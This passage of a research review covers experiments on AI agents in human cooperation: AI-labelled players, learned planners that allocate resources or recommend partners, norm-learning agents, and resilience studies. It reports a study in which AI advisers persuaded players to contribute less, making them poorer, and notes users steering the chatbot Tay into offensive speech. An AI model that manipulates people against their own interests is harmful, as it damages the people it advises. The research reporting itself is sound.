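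The program either always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Players saw the group's total contribution after each round but not each player's contribution, and they could not talk to each other.

Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. Participants gave 0.4 fewer tokens on average when they thought the fourth player was an AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. The interval excludes differences of 5 tokens or more, which is good evidence that the label had little effect, although the researchers chose that limit after registering their plans. The label also did not significantly change how often participants cooperated in a single Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards.

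The program's behaviour had no significant effect on contributions either. People responded to how much the group had given in the previous round. But the program was only one of four contributors, and people couldn't tell which contribution came from it, so a program that gave nothing looked much the same to them as one that gave everything.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Wang and colleagues found a penalty for two kinds of labelled machine, while Mutzner and colleagues found no effect of the label. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the agents in Wang and colleagues' study also behaved differently from the real people they were compared with. The penalty could therefore come from the behaviour as well as the label. The study's main results were the same among students who didn't know what they were playing with, which suggests that behaviour mattered a great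 deal.

But labels seem to matter in some settings. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Letting players punish one another made people cooperate more with machines, but the difference disappeared only when players could both punish and reward one another.

Several differences between the designs could explain when a label matters:

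- Feedback: Wang and colleagues' students saw what each partner chose. Mutzner and colleagues' participants saw only a total, so they had nothing specific to blame on the machine or credit it with.
- Communication: The students exchanged messages, so a partner could make a promise and then break it. In the public goods game, nobody could promise anything.
- Anonymity: A player whom nobody can identify has no reputation to protect. In Clean Up, people contributed much less under these conditions, even though all the players were human.
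- Numbers: The students had a machine as their only partner, while the public goods groups were mostly human. A person who holds back in a mostly human group also harms other people.

Researchers could separate these explanations with one experiment. They would use the same public goods game and the same three programs, and describe each program as a human in half of the groups and as an AI in the other half. Some groups would see only the total contribution, and others would see each player's contribution. Within each of these two conditions, only some groups would be allowed to send messages before contributing. Other groups would have one person and three programs.

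If feedback is the reason, the label should matter once contributions are visible, even without messages. If broken promises are the reason, the label should matter only when players can send messages. If people mainly respond to behaviour, visible contributions should make them treat the free-riding program differently from the generous one, whatever their labels. The programs would need to send the same messages under both labels, so that wording could not cause the difference. The researchers should also report what each person earned, because a program that people exploit can raise their earnings while cooperation falls.

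### A planner for a common resource

Agents can also affect cooperation by deciding what people receive. Simulated planners have failed when they divide resources equally or strictly in proportion to contributions, and both rules also have problems when used with people. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested both rules against a learned planner in a game for four people.

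The group starts with a pool of 200 units, which is also the maximum. In each round, the planner divides the pool among the players, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, so the pool stays full if players return about 71% of what they receive. With equal shares, each player gets 50, returns about 36 and keeps about 14. A player who keeps all 50 gets 36 more that round, but the next pool shrinks to 150.

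That player still receives a quarter of the smaller pool under the equal rule, but nothing under the proportional rule. The proportional rule therefore discourages free-riding, but a single defection excludes a player for good, because someone with nothing can't return anything in the next round.

The researchers developed the planner in four steps:

1. They recorded 537 games in which people played under a range of rules, including random ones and early versions of the planner.
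2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people. Each network predicted how much a player would return, given the offers, the previous contributions and the size of the pool.
3. They trained the planner with reinforcement learning on games among these simulated players. Its reward was the total amount that all four players kept.
4. They tested the finished planner with new participants.

The first test involved 640 people in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule. The "mixed" rule gives equal and proportional shares the same weight.

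| Rule | Games lasting all 40 rounds | Games lasting with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | about 35% |

Players kept about 150% more in total under the learned planner than under the proportional rule, the next best. The Gini coefficient was also lower, at a little over 0.2 compared with nearly 0.4, although the planner had no instruction to promote equality.

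The trained agent differed from the simple rules mainly in how it treated free-riders. It usually gave them nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was nearly full. Unlike equal sharing, temporary exclusion penalized free-riding, but it still let the player contribute again later.

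Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. For a pool of size R, it gives equal shares a weight of (R/200)²² and proportional shares the remaining weight. The weight on equal shares is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so the pool has to recover almost completely before free-riders get much. In a second experiment, people kept about as much under this rule as under the learned planner and divided it more equally.

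In a third experiment, a planner trained on more data produced a somewhat larger total than the simple rule but also more inequality. Players preferred the simple rule, which they rated as fairer and easier to understand. The explanations may have influenced these judgments, because the researchers told players how the simple rule worked but described only the goal of the learned planner.

These results held as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, the total rose from the first game to the third under the learned planner and fell under the proportional rule. But all participants came from the UK and the US, and they couldn't talk to each other or switch to a different planner. The planner also received exact data on every contribution and controlled the whole pool, which few real institutions do.

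### A planner that recommends partners

A planner with less power can still help by suggesting who should interact with whom. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) studied groups of 16 people who played 15 rounds of a game on a network. Players who cooperated paid 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.10. With three cooperating neighbours, a player earned 0.15 by cooperating and 0.30 by defecting. After each round, the planner recommended making or breaking links, and players could refuse.

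The researchers trained the planner on simulated players whose behaviour was fitted to data from people. They compared the planner with a network that never changed, with random recommendations, and with a rule that separated defectors from cooperators. On average, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start.

| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42.8% |
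| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separating defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The learned planner nearly always linked cooperators with each other and broke links between defectors. Early in the game, it also often linked defectors to cooperators, but later it protected the cooperators more. Defectors therefore ended up with few neighbours, almost all of whom cooperated.

On average, these defectors never earned less than the cooperators, so players had no immediate financial reason to start cooperating. The researchers suggest that people were following a norm or wanted to be fair. An agent that responded only to its own payoff would probably have kept defecting, so a planner designed for such agents might not have found this approach.

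To check their interpretation, the researchers wrote a simple rule that copied the planner's treatment of defectors. For example, it recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule worked as well as the learned planner. Cooperation fell under another rule that created about as many links without considering players' choices, so the number of links did not explain the success. Cooperation fell even faster under a third rule that created as many links as possible.

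The comparison with separating defectors is less conclusive. That approach comes partly from *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), in which programs raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4% by changing links within human groups. The version that McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues tested only slowed the decline in cooperation, so the learned planner may not be better than the original version.

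This planner was more forgiving than the one for the common pool. Forgiveness did the group little harm because a defector with few neighbours could take little from it, whereas a free-rider in the common pool could take a full share every round.

### Advice to cooperate and advice to be selfish

An adviser has even less power than either planner because it can only talk to people. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advisers with 1,283 people, most of them in groups of five. In each of five rounds, players had 10 tokens each and had to contribute an average of 6 to prevent a flood. If they did, everyone kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost them.

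If all five players give 6 tokens, each keeps 4. If all give 5, each has a 20% chance of keeping 5, so each keeps only 1 on average. Small reductions in contributions can therefore greatly reduce what players keep on average.

Players in the control groups only chose a contribution. The others made an initial choice, then either read a short message in favour of contributing or talked with an AI adviser for at least 30 seconds, and could then revise it. Some advisers encouraged cooperation and others encouraged selfishness. Personalised advisers also adjusted their arguments to the player's social value orientation, measured with a questionnaire.

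| Condition | Rounds in which the group gave enough (of 5) | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Short message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative adviser | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative adviser, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish adviser | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish adviser, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

Cooperative advice clearly raised contributions at first, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Selfish advice had a larger effect that lasted the whole game, and it made players poorer because their groups failed more often. The adviser repeated the selfish advice every round, so the experiment didn't test whether people would stay selfish after it stopped.

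Møller and colleagues warn that it may be easier to persuade people to be selfish than to cooperate, but their design can't fully establish this. Selfish advisers suggested cutting contributions by 2 to 3 tokens, while cooperative ones usually suggested adding only 1. Cooperative advisers also had less room to make a difference, because the control groups already gave enough in three rounds out of four and had no reason to give much more than 6 tokens each. A fairer comparison would have both kinds of adviser suggest changes of the same size, in a game where groups succeed about half the time without advice.

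The effects also depended on the players' orientation. Cooperative players changed their contributions only when given selfish advice, while individualistic players contributed more when given personalised cooperative advice. Groups with many cooperative members may therefore gain little from a cooperative adviser but still be vulnerable to a selfish one.

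## Whether agents can remain members of a human community

Most of the experiments with people lasted a single session, which is too short for anyone's circumstances to change. An agent that schedules a building's electricity or moderates a forum may stay for years. During that time, members' needs change, people join and leave, and the group revises its rules. Developers also retrain the agents, and people learn the agents' behavior and adjust to it.

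### What a fixed weight misses

Suppose a designer gives an agent in the common fund an altruism weight of 0.4. With four members the threshold is 1/3, so the agent contributes whatever the others do. Each kind of change can upset this:

- Membership: In a group of n members, the threshold is (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which reaches 0.4 at six members. When a seventh joins, the agent stops contributing, although each contribution still adds 1 unit to the total.
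- Needs: One member falls ill and needs 2.5 units instead of 1. Full contribution still gives everyone 2 units and the agent's reward stays the same, so it has no signal that anyone is short.
- Norms: The members discover that the fund harms outsiders and agree to stop using it. The agent keeps contributing because its reward takes no account of the agreement.
- People's behaviour: The other three members are people, and they notice that the agent always contributes. If they keep their units, they end with 1.5 each and the agent ends with 0.5. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.
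- Retraining: In the Prisoner's Dilemma with logarithmic payoffs, a weight between 0.16 and 0.76 sustained cooperation only while the partner cooperated. If an update makes the partner defect for a while, the agent may learn to defect too, and its weight then gives it no reason to start cooperating again.

The designer could reset the weight after each change, but would have to notice the change and work out the new weight. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to theories that explain human norms by fixed rewards. The modeller has to reduce much of social life to a few numbers, and small changes in those numbers can change the result. The paper describes norms as dependent on context, largely arbitrary and quick to change. The main alternative to a fixed objective is therefore an agent that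 learns a community's norms from the community.

### Learning from public sanctions

A sanction is any act that shows approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a frown. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn from sanctions everyone can see. Drivers can't publish their rewards, but they can honk at one another, so this approach avoids the need to share rewards. It works as follows:

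1. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the software records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent can read the whole record.
2. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that a member of the group would disapprove.
3. An agent that fires gets a bonus if its classifier puts that probability at 50% or more. Otherwise it gets a penalty, which was twice the size of the bonus in the main experiments.
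4. The agent trains its policy on its ordinary reward plus these bonuses and penalties. It learns to sanction what the group sanctions, and to avoid behaviour that gets it hit.

The researchers tested these agents in two games where the group has to agree on what work to do and get members to do it. In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game from the 2023 contest, half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green. A variant of Clean Up has two kinds of pollution, and no apples grow if the group cleans both equally. An agent's colour showed what it had last planted or cleaned, so free-riders were easy to spot.

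Groups with classifiers agreed on one kind of work more often than ordinary learners did, and they earned more on average even after subtracting the penalties for being hit. They fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from whom they hit rather than from less punishment.

The agents did not always agree on a good norm, and some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and hit those who didn't, the classifiers learned this pattern and the bonuses strengthened it.

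A more serious limitation for a long-term member is that the researchers had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they kept training it, the group's return rose early and then fell. They suggest that once a punished behaviour disappears, the network gets no new examples of it and may stop predicting the group's disapproval. But a frozen classifier can't adapt if a norm changes later, so freezing it brings back the problem of the fixed weight.

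Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still did better than ordinary learners, though not as well as those with the public record. This is encouraging because few communities keep a complete record of who disapproved of what.

### Why arbitrary rules can help

Many human norms, such as what colour to wear to a funeral, have no direct effect on anyone's material welfare. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) that such a rule can help a group learn to enforce a useful one.

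Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 types of berry was poisonous. An agent that ate it began to earn only 1 point per berry about 100 steps later, and this delay made the cause hard to identify. Some populations had no rules. In others, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the other agents. A third set of populations had this taboo and another against eating a harmless berry.

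Hitting another agent took 20 points from the attacker and 35 from the target. If the target had broken a taboo, the attacker also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The group as a whole lost 20 points from a correct punishment and 55 when an agent hit someone innocent. Since a poisoned agent lost 3 points per berry, a correct punishment made up for the group's 20-point loss only if it prevented poisoning from reducing the reward for at least seven later berries.

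Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Populations with two taboos broke the rules more often at first, which gave them more practice at recognising and punishing offenders. They then learned more quickly to comply and avoided the poison better than populations with only the useful taboo. Some populations with one taboo also relapsed into hitting innocent agents, but those with two did not.

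The arbitrary rule had a drawback, since punishing someone for eating a harmless berry prevents no harm. The rule clearly raised the group's total return only in the third and fourth tenths of training. It might be useful for longer in a community where members come and go. Köster and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which arbitrary rules that imposed little burden gave members more opportunities to see whether the group was still enforcing its rules.

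The experiment doesn't explain where rules come from, because the software supplied the taboos, marked the offenders and paid agents to punish them.

### Doing what the setting calls for

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, go further and reject the search for a single set of values that an agent should serve. They argue that a society's members can stay together despite disagreeing about basic values because they have ways to settle conflicts. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which depends on the setting. For example, a joke may be appropriate from an AI assistant that helps write comedy but not from one that helps a kindergarten teacher.

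One theory holds that people usually choose by asking, in effect, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" rather than by calculating rewards. They draw the answer from experience, much as a language model continues a text. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) compares searching for shared values to an astronomer trying to see something that is already there, and the alternative to a tailor sewing together pieces that don't match.

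Leibo and colleagues (2024) propose that each community should adapt its own copy of a general model. The community would write down the rules it can state. The model would learn the rest from members' reactions, past moderation decisions and the way members correct one another. It would keep learning, but a new norm would take effect only after passing safety tests.

The delay protects against manipulation. In 2016, a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to use offensive language, and the company withdrew it within a day. Tay had no way to identify which users were reliable guides to what the wider community would accept.

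Teaching an agent is also a public good. Suppose correcting an agent takes a member one minute and saves each of the group's 30 members five seconds. The group saves two and a half minutes, but the member who made the correction loses 55 seconds. Most members would therefore prefer to leave the teaching to others, and the agent may end up with the norms of the few who teach it. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this free-rider problem but note that people who correct others can gain trust by showing that they belong to the group.

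### Newcomers that copy too much

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call the ability this requires "normative competence". A competent agent detects sanctions, works out which behaviour caused them, and changes what it does. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this.

A small model, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, joined two other models that were discussing difficult exam questions. The other two followed a hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". They shared their reasoning, which helped the small model answer correctly, if its message also followed the norm, and otherwise replied only "No response." The researchers used 48 such norms, most of them too odd for a model to have learned in its original training.

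A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten discussions rarely learned the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Newcomers did much better with an added module that studied the discussions and edited their messages to fit, though the results varied with the type of norm and the model the module used.

The researchers then gave the established members personal habits that the group did not enforce. For example, one might write in lower case and another might use many exclamation marks. A careful observer could tell that lower case was optional, because the member who didn't use it was never shut out. But the newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. Modules that compared accepted messages with rejected ones reduced the copying without eliminating it.

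Making the habits a disadvantage didn't help. When the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply. Children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The word limit itself may explain part of the fall, since some norms concerned length.

An agent that copies every habit it sees may do no harm by picking up a member's use of exclamation marks, but picking up one member's rudeness to newcomers is a bigger problem.

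### When the community's norms are unfair

An agent can also learn a norm correctly and do harm by following it. Suppose the members of the common fund expect one member always to contribute, and punish only that member for keeping its unit. The contributor then ends with only 0.5 units. An agent that learned from sanctions would see a clear pattern and help enforce the norm.

Leibo and colleagues cite research showing a similar pattern in real workplaces, where women volunteer for unrewarding tasks more often than men, are asked to do them more often and agree more often. An agent that learned whom to ask from this pattern would pass more of the work to women. Leibo and colleagues also accept that people once considered slavery appropriate. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that their method could select deeply unfair norms in some games, and that maintaining any norm takes effort that may not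 be worthwhile.

Norms can also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes robots that learn norms from children's stories, which may reflect ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned. Such robots could help an obsolete norm persist. This objection is weaker against agents that keep learning from current members than against agents that learn once and then stop.

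On this view, what an agent learns has to stay within limits set by welfare or rights. Defenders of norm learning have three replies, which partly accept the point:

- Communities exist within a wider legal order. Hadfield and colleagues note that in the United States a religious group may shun members for immodest dress but may not abuse children. An agent could follow local norms within the same limits. The law can be unfair too, but courts and legislatures can change it without destroying the order that people rely on.
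- The company that supplies the general model can keep basic safeguards in every copy. Leibo and colleagues admit that it will be very hard to decide when the company should overrule a community.
- Members can leave. Communities that tolerate discrimination may then attract few newcomers. But leaving can mean losing friends or a home, as Leibo and colleagues partly concede, and the people a norm treats worst may be the least able to go.

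The first two replies are stronger than the third because they protect people who have to stay. They also suggest that the agent could learn how to behave from the community but reject any norm that would push a member below a set minimum. A minimum of 1 unit in the common fund would rule out the exploitative norm above, however consistently the group enforced it. Someone would still have to choose the minimum, and members would need a way to revise it as their needs change, without the agent's influence.

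### Recovering from a disruption

A long-term group also has to survive sudden shocks. Cooperative resilience is a group's ability to maintain its members' welfare during a disruption and restore it afterwards. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) trained agents for such resilience in a small version of Commons Harvest.

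They measured resilience by comparing a disrupted episode with an undisrupted one on four indicators: what each agent ate, how many apples remained, how unequal the shares were and how long agents went without food. Suppose apples disappear at step 500 of 1,000. An indicator averages 40% of its normal level for the next 100 steps and 80% for the last 400. Its score is

(500 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.8 × 400) / 1,000 = 0.86

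(The paper's printed formula uses totals over time, where this example uses averages. Taken literally, it would give a group that lost nothing a score far above 1.) The overall score is the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the worst indicator. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.6, while an ordinary average would give 0.75.

The researchers used this score to rank 500 episodes of random play, then fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to the more resilient episodes. The function depended on six hand-chosen features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest apple. The researchers then trained agents on this learned reward combined with the usual reward for eating apples, without ever giving them the score itself.

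In the main test, two agents shared one tree for up to 5,000 steps and faced three disruptions: some apples disappeared, regrowth slowed for a time, and then one agent moved at random for 150 steps. The agents ate the last apple in only 13.2% of 500 episodes. They also ate more in total and kept the tree alive longer than agents trained in three other ways. Their resilience score was significantly higher than that of selfish learners, but not significantly higher than that of agents trained with QMIX, a standard method for teams.

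A larger test had four agents, three trees and one disruption.

| Agents | Resilience | Apples eaten | Steps survived (of 2,000) | Episodes in which the last apple was eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and individual reward | 0.89 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| Individual reward only | 0.81 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| Random | 0.27 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The agents trained on the combined reward again ate more and lasted longer than the selfish ones, but the difference in resilience was not statistically significant. The evidence that the method prevents collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it achieves its goal of improving resilience.

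The agents could also see the whole map, and the scoring required the researchers to know when each disruption began. The disruptions affected the apples or one agent's control of its movements. No member left permanently, and the members' needs and norms did not change.

Experience with varied conditions may matter as much as the reward. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) reports that reinforcement learners generally coped better than language-model agents, and attributes this to the learners' training on varied episodes. Larger shocks did not always do more damage. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) treats resilience as a property of both people and artificial agents, so researchers can compare the two.

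### Evidence from real communities

In November 2022, researchers put about 100 traffic-smoothing cars into rush-hour traffic on a Tennessee highway for a week. That is long enough to test whether such cars reduce stop-and-go traffic, but too short to show whether other drivers would learn to cut in front of them or whether the cars' owners would eventually switch the system off.

Some problems appear only after agents have been in place for a while. Yasseri and colleagues cite Wikipedia bots that developed persistent conflicts with one another over a long period. People's habits can change too. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people drove robotic vehicles by remote control, with automatic braking or steering in some conditions. The assistance affected how people returned one another's concessions, which would not have been visible in a measure of immediate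 driving performance. The researchers also kept observing the pairs after switching the assistance off.

Shared energy would be a good setting for a longer study, because households have different needs and can say what they are. Researchers could recruit 60 apartment buildings whose residents share solar panels and a battery, and randomly assign each building to one of three systems. In the first, an agent would learn from residents' complaints and approval, but would have to guarantee each household a minimum supply. The second would use an agent with fixed weights, and the third a simple published rule with no learning. The study would have to compare whole buildings, because one household's use affects its neighbours.

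The study should run for at least 18 months, to cover every season and a normal turnover of residents. The researchers would retrain the agents on random dates, to separate the effects of an update from those of the weather. Residents could vote to change the rules, for example to reserve power for medical equipment, and the researchers would count how many days each system took to comply. In the last two months, they would switch the agents off in half the buildings to see whether residents still cooperated.

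Every month, the researchers would record:

- each household's bill and the number of hours it fell below its minimum
- the cost of computing, monitoring and repairs, and the time residents spent giving feedback
- residents' satisfaction, and whether they considered the division fair
- whose complaints changed the agent's behaviour and whose did not.

Residents would need the right to leave at any time, keep an ordinary electricity supply at a normal price and have their data deleted. The researchers should ask those who leave to keep answering the questionnaire. Suppose 15 of 20 households rate the system 8 out of 10 and the other five rate it 2, for an average of 6.5. If the five leave and the researchers stop collecting their ratings, the average rises to 8, although the system hasn't improved for anyone.
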